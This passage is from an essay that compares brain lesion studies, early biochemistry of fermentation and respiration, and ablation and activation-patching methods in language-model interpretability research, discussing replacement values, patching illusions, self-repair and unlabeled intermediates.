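Rudebeck and colleagues then used aspiration to remove only a narrow strip at the back of the region in three monkeys. This small lesion produced both the errors after a switch and the loss of fear, probably because many fibers pass close to the strip on their way to other areas. In *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024) identified one candidate, the fibers that supply the chemical messenger acetylcholine to part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a neighboring region. After removing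 the orbitofrontal cortex on one side in three monkeys, they found signs that this supply had fallen on that side. They did not test the monkeys' behavior, so it is uncertain whether this loss explains the errors. Lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex do impair performance on the switching task in rodents and some South American monkeys, and this difference between species is unexplained.

The earlier experimenters reasonably assumed that if monkeys cannot do something without a region, the region contributes to it. They went wrong because, when they removed the region, they also unknowingly cut nerve fibers belonging to neighboring regions. Once Rudebeck and colleagues could spare those fibers, much the same rule led to a better answer.

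Strokes cause a subtler problem because the layout of the arteries affects which areas are damaged together. Suppose that damage to either half of area A abolishes an ability, that area B is not involved, and that every stroke that reaches A also damages B. Of 100 patients who have lost the ability, 50 have damage to the upper half of A, 50 to the lower half, and all 100 to B. Of 100 patients who still have it, none have damage to A and 10 have damage to B. An analyst who checks one location at a time will find the strongest association in B.

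Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) measured the size of such errors in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, using scans of 581 stroke patients. They simulated symptoms, because nobody knows for certain which parts of the brain real ones depend on. For each simulation, they chose a point in the brain, assumed that a function depended on it, and labeled each patient as impaired if the stroke had reached that point. They then ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from the true point to the center of the area it identified. The errors followed the branches of the arteries and averaged 15.7 millimeters across 90,469 points, enough to move a function into a different lobe.

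In a more realistic simulation, damage to either of two separate areas usually caused a deficit. The standard analysis placed the function mostly in a third area, the superior temporal gyrus. A study of real patients had located spatial neglect, a failure to notice one side of the world, in the same gyrus. Mah and colleagues conclude that damage to the other two areas could have produced this result, not that the result was wrong.

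More patients would not help, because their arteries have much the same layout. Mah and colleagues got a better result from the same scans with a program that analyzed damage across the whole brain at once. It recovered both areas in the simulation. In the example with A and B, such a program can learn from the 10 patients who have damage to B but no deficit. The standard method was therefore partly at fault, because it treated damage at each point as independent of damage elsewhere. This is still an error of access as defined here, since the assumption would hold if an experimenter could damage A and B separately. Nachev, one of the researchers, stressed in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* (2014) that the main difficulty is the structure of lesions, not how widely the brain distributes its functions.

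Some of these errors may persist after the instruments that caused them are replaced. *Brain disconnections link structural connectivity with function and behaviour* (Thiebaut de Schotten, Foulon and Nachev, 2020) estimated which connections 1,333 strokes had cut, and did the same for artificial lesions of equal size at random positions. The real strokes matched maps of healthy people's brain activity during tasks more closely than the artificial lesions did. The paper suggests that strokes, by repeatedly damaging the same places, influenced which abilities neurologists came to regard as a single function, and so which tasks people perform in scanners today. The evidence is indirect, since real strokes might match better simply because they cut the brain's wiring in a more orderly way than random lesions do. But if the suggestion is right, limited access gave researchers a faulty list of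 functions that perfect instruments would not correct.

### What exact ablation removes

A researcher who ablates an attention head does not have these problems. The program overwrites only that head's output, so no one has to check afterward whether the ablation hit its target. Later components respond to the loss of the head, but the procedure does not damage them directly.

She can also compare the same network on the same text with and without the head, whereas Rudebeck and colleagues had to compare different monkeys, whose lesions covered 64 to 96 percent of the region.

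An ablation can still do something like cutting passing fibers. If a researcher overwrites the whole residual stream at some layer, she also erases everything that earlier components have added to it. But she knows this in advance, and she can change a single component's contribution instead. Spatial imprecision is therefore no longer a serious source of error, provided she has chosen the component she means to test.

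Unlike a surgeon making a lesion, a researcher performing an exact ablation must choose a value to replace each ablated unit's output, because the next step of the network's calculation uses a number from every unit. Zero is only one of the possible values.

### Zero, average and resampled values

Suppose a model answers questions with two options, and a researcher measures its margin, the score of the right option minus the score of the wrong one. On one question the margin is 4. A certain unit adds 0.4 times its activation to the margin. This unit is steady, and stays near 2.5 on every question. Compare it with a switching unit that has the same weight but is at 5 on half of the questions and at 0 on the rest. Both have an average of 2.5, but ablation gives very different results:

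| Replacement value | Steady unit, now at 2.6 | Switching unit, now at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Margin falls by 26% | Margin falls by 50% |
| Average over all questions (2.5) | Falls by 1% | Falls by 25% |
| Value from another question | Falls by 2% if that value is 2.4 | Falls by 0% or 50%, depending on the question |

Setting a unit to zero measures how much the answer depends on everything the unit contributes, including any part that never changes. Nearly all of the steady unit's contribution is constant. The network relies on it much as it would on a fixed number added to the score, but it doesn't help distinguish one question from another. The steady unit also never outputs zero on its own, so setting it to zero may make the network behave oddly for that reason alone.

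Replacing a unit's value with its average preserves the constant part, so the researcher learns how much the output depends on the unit's departure from its usual level. But an average may be just as unnatural as zero, since the switching unit is never at 2.5. Researchers can instead use the unit's value from another question, which is called resampling. The unit really does take that value, but the result depends on which question it comes from.

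Yavuz (2026) found a real group of neurons that behaves like the steady unit. In the first study of *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons mainly for the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing them all lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also passed other common checks, as their separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect and zeroing them lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten new questions.

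When Yavuz replaced the activations with values from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved. Without this test, a researcher might have reported that she had found where the model stores its knowledge of capitals. The neurons had a typical activation of about 2.5, and it typically varied by only 0.12 from one question to the next. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, and still did when Yavuz swapped the order of the options. Yavuz found no sign that the neurons' contribution concerns Paris in particular.

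The neurons may still do something more specific than supply a constant. All the replacement values came from other capital questions, so the swap could not test whether the neurons carry information those questions share, such as their subject or two-option format. Values from a recipe or a poem might have changed the answers. The choice of neurons also matters, because Yavuz ranked candidates partly by multiplying each activation by the margin's sensitivity to it, which favors neurons with large, steady activations.

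The experiment tested only two layers of one model on twenty questions, and in a second study Yavuz selected other neurons for which swapped values did matter. The experiment therefore cannot show how often zeroing misleads researchers, but it does show that zeroing can mislead them even when they intervene exactly, compare the neurons with random ones and repeat the result on new questions. A researcher who concluded from the 27 percent that the neurons store facts about capitals would be making a conceptual error, since she could have run the swap at any time and did not see the need.

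The history of brain lesions offers little direct guidance on this choice, because a surgeon can remove a region but cannot reproduce the exact activity it had at an earlier time.

### Patching along a direction

Patching in a value from another input avoids some of the trouble with setting activations to zero, but patching only part of an activation can still put the network in a state it never enters on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens. A subspace is a direction, or a set of directions, in the space of activations. Researchers often patch along one direction because they suspect that a property is spread over many neurons.

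A hypothetical layer with two neurons illustrates the problem on the names task from GPT-2 small. The first neuron is 1 when John is the giver and −1 when Mary is, but no later part of the network uses it. The second strongly influences the predicted name, but it is 0 on all ordinary texts. The activations are therefore $(1, 0)$ for John and $(-1, 0)$ for Mary, and neither neuron helps the network distinguish the two cases.

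Now the researcher patches along the diagonal between the two neurons, the direction $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1)$. The John text has the value $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}$ along this direction and the Mary text has $-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}$. To put Mary's value into the run on the John text, she has to move the activations by the difference:

$$(1,0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1) = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1)$$

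The second neuron is now at −1, a value it never has on ordinary texts, and the predicted name changes. The researcher has used a difference in the first neuron, which has no effect on the prediction, to switch on a normally dormant pathway. The result looks as if she has found the direction in which the network represents the giver. If she had copied both neurons in full, the activations would have become $(-1,0)$ and the prediction would have stayed the same.

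A researcher is unlikely to choose such a diagonal by accident, but some methods search automatically for the direction with the largest effect when patched, and these diagonals score well. Makelov and colleagues reported examples from the names task in GPT-2 small and from a test of factual recall, but they also described a case in which patching a subspace gave a trustworthy result.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed one of these search methods, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and want to keep. They also attributed the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

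The first objection is a good reason not to dismiss a direction just because part of it has no effect by itself. If a network spreads a property over many neurons, some may well contribute little to a given prediction. But the arithmetic of the two-neuron case still holds, so a successful patch is not enough to show that the network normally uses the direction. The remaining disagreement is about how often such cases occur in trained networks and how to recognize them. A researcher can at least patch the whole activation as well, and be suspicious if that has a much smaller effect than patching one direction.

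### Unstated assumptions

Anyone who draws a conclusion from a patch therefore assumes that it did not open a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state such assumptions whenever they make a causal claim. For activation patching, they also list the assumptions that the chosen components include every route by which the network produces the behavior and that the score used to judge the output captures the property of interest.

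In May 2026, Lin and Liu published an audit of ten papers, including several of the field's best known. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have falsified the central assumptions, though three had partial checks. Five treated a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation's effect, as support for a causal claim without explaining why it was enough. Only two clearly distinguished the measure from the claim, and one of them was the paper by Makelov and colleagues. In a second audit, two people assessed 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions.

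These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. For the 30 papers, the coders had little more than titles and abstracts, where few people would list assumptions, and they agreed only 57 percent of the time on how much a paper disclosed. A paper can also test an assumption thoroughly without giving it a heading.

Lin and Liu take their standard from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect usually have to explain why their data support it. Economists often cannot run the experiment they would like, so much of their explanation concerns hidden differences between the groups they compare. The comparison with network research is imperfect because a researcher who runs the same text through a network twice has no such differences to explain. She should instead report which value she put in place of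 the original activation and which input it came from.

Researchers can leave out even how they removed a component. Yavuz began from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, which removed 18 neurons from the larger model Qwen3-32B. This changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers barely affected its confidence in "Scar". Goodfire could identify every neuron it had removed, while Goltz and Ferrier could not have come close to that precision. But according to Yavuz, Goodfire's public account does not specify how it removed the neurons, so readers cannot tell whether they carried information about the riddle or a steady signal that the model needs for many answers.

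## Recovery in animals and compensation in networks

Even a perfectly placed lesion affects more than the tissue it removes, because the rest of the brain changes in response. If an animal regains an ability over the following weeks, an investigator who tests it late may conclude that the removed part never contributed. If the investigator tests it immediately, healthy areas that have suddenly lost some of their input may not be working properly, and the investigator may attribute one of their functions to the removed part.

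### Von Monakow and Lashley

In 1861, the American physician John Call Dalton described pigeons with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The birds became badly uncoordinated but then recovered well. *The Monakow Concept of Diaschisis* (Finger, Koehler and Jagella, 2004) reports that Dalton saw two possible explanations. The rest of the cerebellum might have taken over the missing part's work, or the injury might have temporarily disabled the rest of the cerebellum, which then resumed its own work. The recovery looks the same in both cases, but a takeover would mean that the missing part used to coordinate movement, while under the second explanation it may have had little to do with coordination.

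Constantin von Monakow, a neurologist in Zurich, thought that surviving areas usually resumed their own work. In 1902 he introduced the word *diaschisis* for a drop in the activity of healthy areas that have lost nerve connections from a damaged one. He distinguished it from swelling and disturbed blood flow, which affect the brain more generally, because it occurs only where fibers from the injured area end. He used it to explain why some right-handed patients temporarily lost their speech after damage to the right side of the brain. Their speech areas were probably on the left, and he suggested that the injury had silenced the matching place there.

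He concluded that locating the damage behind a symptom is different from locating a function. In his view, researchers should rely only on symptoms that remain after diaschisis has passed, and even those could mislead them, because distant areas would still lack some of their usual input. He also doubted that one area could take over another's work without harming its own.

Von Monakow weakened the theory by allowing that diaschisis could sometimes last indefinitely, because a defender could then attribute any symptom, temporary or permanent, to some distant area. According to *Diaschisis* (Carrera and Tononi, 2014), the later evidence is mixed. From the late 1970s, brain scans showed reduced metabolism far from the site of a stroke. These reductions helped explain patients' symptoms after damage beneath the cortex, but rarely after damage to the cortex itself. In some patients, metabolism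 in the opposite hemisphere did not fall until days or weeks after the stroke, while they were getting better. Newer measures of how distant areas interact match patients' symptoms more consistently.

The American psychologist Karl Lashley is the best-known advocate of the idea that parts of the cortex can substitute for one another. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he described rats that had lost different amounts of cortex from different places. Their performance in mazes depended on how much they had lost and hardly at all on where. Rats that had learned to choose the brighter of two paths forgot the habit after losing the back of the cortex, but relearned it about as fast as normal rats learn it. Lashley concluded that any surviving part of a functional area can perform the function of the whole area, a property he called equipotentiality.

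The psychologist Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell or touch. A larger lesion is likely to damage more of these senses, so maze errors would increase with the size of the lesion even if each sense had its own area. The brightness task has a similar weakness, because a rat might relearn it using structures below the cortex that also receive signals from the eyes. More precise lesions alone would not have corrected Lashley's conclusion about mazes, because he had made the conceptual error of measuring several abilities with one score.

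### Sudden silencing in rats and finches

Neuroscientists can now avoid slow recovery by briefly silencing an area with a drug or light. The animal has no time to relearn, so many researchers have regarded this as an improvement on lesions. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues tested whether brief silencing brings back the error that worried von Monakow.

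The researchers needed skills that an animal would not practice by accident while it recovered. They trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own highly regular paw movements. They also used the courtship songs of adult zebra finches. Earlier lesion studies had found that the lever skill survives permanent loss of the motor cortex, and that the song survives permanent loss of Nif, a small area that sends signals to the song center HVC.

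Otchy and colleagues injected a silencing drug into the motor cortex of five rats. The rats' success rate fell sharply and their paw movements became disordered, even though the drug probably acted directly on far less tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed. The experimenters later removed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after the operation the rat pressed the lever as well as it had before. In five other rats, stimulating the motor cortex with light for only 50 milliseconds also disrupted the skill.

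The finches showed the same contrast. Five birds with permanent lesions of Nif on both sides began to sing again after two days, and their songs were much the same as before. Five others, with Nif silenced by the drug, usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the babbling was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

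To find out what happens during the two silent days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC on the same side. They analyzed the four of 11 birds that had lost more than 80 percent of the targeted Nif. Background activity in HVC dropped immediately, then recovered over several hours. The birds sang again after 1.3 hours on average, though some of their first songs were badly degraded. Their singing was reliably back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC was back to normal by the third.

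Practice cannot explain the recovery, because the birds with lesions on both sides had not sung in the meantime and the rats had not used the lever. Otchy and colleagues suggest that neurons in HVC adjusted their sensitivity to return to their usual level of activity. They simulated HVC as a chain of neurons, each exciting the next, with extra input from Nif. Without that input, many neurons failed to reach the threshold for firing, so the simulated song slowed down and often stopped early. When the simulated neurons lowered their thresholds, the song ran to the end again. Real birds also sang more slowly and stopped early more often after a lesion, and then recovered. Other mechanisms could produce the same result, and the explanation is less certain for the rats because nobody knows which circuits produce their lever skill.

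Otchy and colleagues distinguish two roles an area can have. An area is *permissive* if other areas need its activity to work but don't get essential information from it. It is *instructive* if it supplies information or a computation that the system cannot get elsewhere. Nif seems to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows. But young finches need Nif to learn a song by imitation, and rats need the motor cortex to learn the lever skill. A researcher who relied only on lesions in trained adults could therefore underestimate both areas.

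If a researcher had concluded that Nif generates the song, the error would have been partly due to a lack of access, since recordings from HVC exposed the problem. But it would also have been an error of reasoning, because someone who assumes that an area performs whatever function stops when it is silenced would have no reason to record from HVC.

### Separating redundancy from recovery

An animal can recover an ability after losing one brain area, then lose it permanently when a second area is destroyed. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, reports that permanent loss of either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, impairs rapid eye movements only temporarily, but that losing both causes a lasting impairment. Similarly, in *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions*, macaques with frontal damage on one side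 improved on a memory task after about eight weeks, but recovered only weakly after a matching lesion on the other side.

These experiments suggest that the surviving area supports the recovered ability. They do not show whether it already supported that ability before the first lesion or took over afterward, because the animals heal and practice for weeks between the two tests. A better design would leave no time for healing or practice.

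In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to remember briefly which movement to make. During the delay, neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides of the brain signaled the coming movement. When the researchers silenced one side with light, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the correct movement after the light went off. When they silenced both sides, the signal did not come back. In other mice they cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that joins the hemispheres, and found that each side could maintain the activity by itself.

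Together, though not individually, these results support the conclusion that a second copy of the information existed before the intervention. The silenced side recovered too quickly for healing or relearning, so the information must have survived somewhere. Recovery failed when both sides were silenced, which indicates that the information had survived in the other hemisphere. The experiment with the severed fibers shows that neither side normally depends on the other to hold the information.

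But a second copy does not always help. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both sides of the frontal cortex while silencing one. Mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and then licked to the left or right. Silencing one side during the wait reduced correct choices only from 83.9 to 77.3 percent on average, but the mice varied. In some, each side kept its information while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left side also erased the information on the right, and neither side recovered it. The right side depended on the left in these mice apparently because they used their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere. In a different group, trained with the pole on the other side, the left hemisphere depended on the right instead.

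A researcher could predict the mouse's choice from activity in either hemisphere during undisturbed trials. Recordings of normal activity would therefore have suggested that all of these mice had a backup, but only some had one that worked. Whether a second copy can replace the first depends partly on whether it stays intact when the first is lost.

### What happens within one run of a network

If a trained network's weights no longer change, a researcher can rule out errors caused by recovery over days or weeks. But even an exact deletion can have distant effects. *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain* (Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues, 2009) simulated a cortex of 998 regions and deleted 50 neighboring regions at a time, with no risk of accidentally cutting fibers that merely passed through the area. One deletion still changed the correlation in activity between 26,384 pairs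 of surviving regions, while another of the same size changed it for only 830 pairs.

In a transformer, later layers can respond to an ablation within the same run. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 when they traced the names task in GPT-2 small for *Interpretability in the Wild*. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, normally copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated all three, the model's margin in favor of that name fell by only about 5 percent. Other heads that had contributed little before, which the researchers called backup name movers, now supplied the name.

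In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole attention layers in a model with 7 billion weights and named it the Hydra effect. For *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text and found that later components usually made up for only part of the loss. The amount varied from one input to another, as Hu and colleagues also stress, and sometimes exceeded the original loss. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

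To measure compensation, researchers separate two effects of an ablation. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when every later component is held at the value it had in the normal run. The *total effect* is the change when the later components are free to respond. The residual stream makes the difference easy to calculate. Let $w$ be the direction in the stream that raises the score of the right name relative to the wrong one. If the ablation changes the output of head $a$ by $\Delta a$ and the output of each later component $j$ by $\Delta_j$, then

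$$\text{total effect} = \underbrace{w \cdot \Delta a}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_j w \cdot \Delta_j}_{\text{offset}}$$

This leaves out a final step, in which the model rescales the whole vector. Here is a hypothetical example with a normal margin of 5:

| Component | Contribution in the normal run | Contribution after the ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
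| Later head that supports the right name | 0.5 | 2.1 | +1.6 |
| Later head that opposes the right name | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Everything else | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Margin | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |

The direct effect is −3.0, but the later heads offset 2.4 of it, or 80 percent, so the total effect is −0.6. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would underestimate the head's normal contribution by a factor of five.

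Goltz could not make this calculation. He could observe how his dog behaved after the operation, but he could not hold the rest of its brain in its earlier state or measure how much each surviving area had changed. The network researcher can do both. She can also test her explanation by holding just one later head at its normal value. If she holds the opposing head in the table, the margin should fall to 3.6, provided the other components do not depend on that head.

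She still has to interpret the offset as a net figure. Some later components may do less because they lose their usual input, while others do more. An offset of +2.4 could be 3.4 points of compensation minus 1 point of further damage. The direct effect also doesn't measure a head's overall importance, because a head that works entirely by passing information to later heads has a direct effect of zero, even if the model fails without it.

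Compensation can also occur without a backup. The opposing head in the table doesn't replace the missing name, but its opposition weakens because it has less to oppose. Rushing and Nanda found small groups of neurons that behave roughly this way. They also found that the final rescaling could restore up to 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 2 points to a margin of 10, and removing it shortens the vector by 5 percent. The model divides by the vector's length, so the other components' 8 points become about 8.4. This restores about a fifth of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

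### Sudden loss of input in a network

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is, as silencing did with Nif. If a later head needs a steady signal to work, setting the source of that signal to zero disables the later head. A researcher may then mistakenly attribute the later head's function to the source.

The finches' recovery revealed the mistake, because birds without Nif could sing normally two days later. Repeating the test on a network with fixed weights would not reveal such a mistake, because the network's later heads do not adjust their sensitivity and will fail in the same way each time.

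Unlike Otchy and colleagues, however, she can replace the source's activation with its average, so that later heads still receive the steady signal. If the behavior survives this replacement but fails when she sets the activation to zero, the component's role on those inputs is probably permissive. Yavuz's 12 neurons seem to be permissive, at least for questions about capitals.

Later components may still respond to the average in unusual ways. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* (2021) describes similarly irregular responses in monkeys. When experimenters silenced neurons at one site in the visual cortex, some nearby neurons became less active, some became more active, and some did both at different times. A network researcher can at least record every such change and repeat the test with several replacement values.

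### Further training after an ablation

Retraining a network after removing a component makes slow recovery possible again. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Michelle Lo and colleagues removed neurons that represented a particular concept from language models and then retrained the models. Performance soon recovered. The concept reappeared partly in earlier layers and partly in neurons that had represented something similar.

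This is closer to a takeover than to diaschisis. Von Monakow doubted that an area could acquire a new function without seriously harming its old one, but Lo and colleagues found that single neurons could combine old and new concepts. Their finding does not show what happens in a brain, which learns by different rules. But it means that anyone who tests a network only after retraining can repeat the old mistake of concluding that the removed neurons never mattered.

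The researcher can easily avoid this if she keeps a copy of the network from before the retraining. She can measure the effect of the ablation in that copy, then save more copies during retraining to see where the concept reappears. She can also retrain the same damaged network twice, once with all its weights free to change and once with a suspected replacement held fixed. If recovery is much slower when the suspected replacement is fixed, that part probably helps with the relearning. No physiologist could run this comparison, because the same injured animal can't recover twice from the same starting point. A researcher who has only the retrained model faces much the same problem as Goltz, except that she can inspect everything in the current model.

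### Components that act only after damage

A complete record does not settle whether a backup head belongs to the normal mechanism. Suppose a head contributes nothing to the answer on ordinary texts but supplies the right name whenever a researcher ablates the name movers. She can measure the head's contribution exactly in both cases and still be unsure whether to include it in the circuit.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues described for the names task has 26 heads, including eight backup name movers. One of their standards was completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike even after a researcher removes the same components from both. A circuit without the backups would fail this test, because once the name movers were removed it could no longer produce the name, while the full model still could. If they had only required the circuit to match the model on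 undamaged runs, they would have had less reason to include the backups.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the Hydra effect as a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same result. That fits a network in which two heads both supply the name on every run. It fits less well if one head is inactive until the other is removed, because the inactive head does not help produce the name while the other is intact.

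Such heads may not exist in order to repair damage. Training with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, could reward backups, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in models trained without dropout. Those models had no missing components during training, so training could not have rewarded compensation for missing components specifically. The later layers' response is more likely to be a side effect of something useful on ordinary runs.

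The researcher can therefore search ordinary text, without any ablation, for cases in which the name movers contribute little and the supposed backups contribute a lot. If she finds them, the backups are part of the normal mechanism for those texts, and calling them backups was misleading. If she finds none after a thorough search, she can leave the backups out of an explanation of how the model produced a name on an ordinary run, but she has to include them to predict whether removing the name movers would take away the ability.

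## Missing intermediates and recorded activations

Flourens and Goltz could see the organ they were cutting, but chemists who studied living cells could measure what went in and what came out, and hardly anything in between. An investigator in that position tends to credit the whole process to one agent, because that is the simplest explanation and he has no observations of the intermediate steps to contradict it. If the process takes a dozen steps, he has wrongly attributed to one part what many parts do together.

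### Zymase and methylglyoxal

Buchner's *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* (1897) described grinding a kilogram of brewer's yeast with sand and pressing half a liter of clear juice from it. When he added sugar, the juice gave off carbon dioxide for days and produced alcohol. It still fermented sugar after he filtered out any remaining cells, although many biologists had believed that only living cells could do this. Buchner concluded that a dissolved protein, which he named zymase, was responsible.

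Zymase is a mixture of about a dozen enzymes. In *The return of metabolism*, Grüning, Agostini and colleagues (2025) count ten enzymatic steps from glucose to pyruvic acid, and yeast needs two more to make alcohol. Biochemists spent several decades purifying these enzymes, according to *The vast landscape of carbohydrate fermentation in prokaryotes*.

Signs that one enzyme was not enough appeared quickly. *Building Interlevel Theories* (Bechtel, 1986) describes how fermentation in the juice slowed sharply after a few minutes. In 1906, Arthur Harden and William Young found that zymase needed a second substance, which survived heating. Adding phosphate also revived the reaction for a while, and the extra carbon dioxide was proportional to the phosphate. They isolated the compound that took up the phosphate, hexosediphosphate, a sugar with two phosphate groups. It was a true intermediate, but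 they dismissed it as a by-product.

Their reason was a rule, accepted by most researchers in the field, that a real intermediate must ferment at least as fast as sugar. Hexosediphosphate fermented very slowly in yeast juice, but Harden and Young did not know that making the juice had destroyed some of the enzymes that process hexosediphosphate.

With phosphates ruled out, biochemists took their candidates from ordinary chemistry. Chemists had broken sugar down with alkalis and believed that a compound called methylglyoxal formed along the way. Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb made it central to the fermentation scheme they published in 1914, which other researchers thought highly of for about 20 years. Yet living yeast could not ferment methylglyoxal, just as it could not ferment hexosediphosphate. Biochemists excused this failure by suggesting that a cell might treat a substance added from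 outside differently from one it had made itself, though they could have excused hexosediphosphate in much the same way. The lecture slides *Mechanistic Ideas of Life* list two further problems: methylglyoxal does not appear in fermentation, and the scheme gave phosphate no role.

In 1933, Gustav Embden and two colleagues replaced the compounds in the scheme with versions that carry phosphate. Other researchers had identified one of these in 1930 but taken it for a side product. According to Bechtel, Embden saw its importance because he was thinking about muscles, which release phosphoric acid when they work. Biochemists now attribute most of that acid to other compounds, so Embden reached a largely correct scheme partly by mistaking the acid's source.

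### Warburg, Wieland and the cytochromes

Cells also burn food with oxygen, a process called respiration. The iron in blood only carries the oxygen to the cells, but the chemist Justus von Liebig thought it caused the burning, as Warburg (1931) recalled in *The oxygen-transferring ferment of respiration*.

During the 1920s, Warburg and Heinrich Wieland each thought one reaction was the key to respiration. Warburg thought an iron compound inside the cell activated oxygen, while Wieland thought an enzyme activated the hydrogen in food. Both had good evidence for the step they favored. Cyanide, which binds to iron, stops cells from respiring, and food molecules gave up hydrogen to a dye only if certain components of the tissue were present. But both men thought that once one of the two substances was activated, it could react directly with the other.

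Several carriers lie between the two reactions. *Dissecting the cytochrome c2–reaction centre interaction in bacterial photosynthesis* describes how the biochemist David Keilin watched some of them, pigments called cytochromes, gain and lose electrons in living tissue. He used a microspectroscope, an instrument that shows which colors of light a small sample absorbs. He proposed that cytochromes form part of a chain that passes electrons from one carrier to the next until they reach oxygen.

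Researchers could observe the cytochromes before they knew what the cytochromes did. By 1931, Warburg accepted that the activation of food comes first, as Wieland's theory required, and he knew that the cytochromes changed inside cells. He still could not tell whether they were part of the normal route, because the observations were also consistent with the cytochromes taking up electrons only when the cell had an unusually large supply of activated food.

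The next missing intermediate was the link between the respiratory chain and the production of ATP, the molecule in which cells store the energy from respiration. From the 1940s, biochemists looked for an energy-rich compound that forms this link, which was reasonable because fermentation has such compounds. Mitchell (1978), in *David Keilin's Respiratory Chain Concept and Its Chemiosmotic Consequences*, recalled that by 1965 the field was "littered with the smouldering conceptual remains" of proposed candidates. In his own theory, which biochemists came to accept, hydrogen ions provide the link instead of a compound. The chain moves them across a membrane, and their return flow drives the production of ATP.

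### What a full list would have settled

Suppose Buchner had had a complete, continuously updated list of the substances in fermenting yeast and could add or remove any of them. He would have seen about a dozen substances form and disappear between sugar and alcohol, and would have had no reason to credit one enzyme with the whole conversion. With the same access, Neuberg and Kerb would have found no methylglyoxal on the route, and Harden and Young could have followed the carbon atoms of sugar into hexosediphosphate and out again in undamaged cells. These errors came mainly from limited access, although biochemists also reasoned badly when they enforced a rule against one candidate and waived it for another.

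With complete access, Warburg could have tested his doubt about the cytochromes by blocking each one in turn and observing where electrons accumulated. A list of the substances in the cell would not have been enough, because a substance can be present without being on the route that electrons take.

The search for the energy-rich compound is a harder case. A complete list would have eliminated every candidate, perhaps in an afternoon. It would also have included hydrogen ions, but these are on both sides of the membrane, and the energy lies in the difference between the sides. A biochemist who was sure that the intermediate had to be a compound could have read the list without recognizing the answer. The error was partly conceptual, and better data might or might not have corrected it.

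### Activations do not come with names

A researcher with complete access to a neural network has a record of every value it calculates between input and output. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Someone who sees only the prompt and the answer cannot tell whether the model first identified the state as Texas or had memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. If the model did identify Texas, the evidence is somewhere in the researcher's record.

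A researcher who has recorded every activation may still have trouble finding an intermediate. Pyruvic acid has the same formula in yeast, in muscle and in a bottle, so a chemist who has isolated some can compare it with a known sample. Harden and Young misjudged the role of hexosediphosphate, but they knew what substance they had. In GPT-2 small, the vector for a token at a given layer is a list of 768 numbers, with no labels to show whether any of them represent an intermediate such as "Texas".

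Even two numbers can be ambiguous. Suppose part of a vector is $(5, 1)$. It may hold two quantities with the values 5 and 1, or it may hold a sum of 6 and a difference of 4, since either pair determines the other. If the next layer doubles the first number, its output is $2 \times 5 = 10$. We can also describe that layer as adding the sum and the difference, which gives $6 + 4 = 10$. Both descriptions are exact and predict the same output for every input.

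A transformer's code gives a researcher no reason to prefer either description of the residual stream. She has some reason to treat single ordinary neurons as units, because the network applies its simple function to each one separately. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so she often cannot say what quantity a neuron holds.

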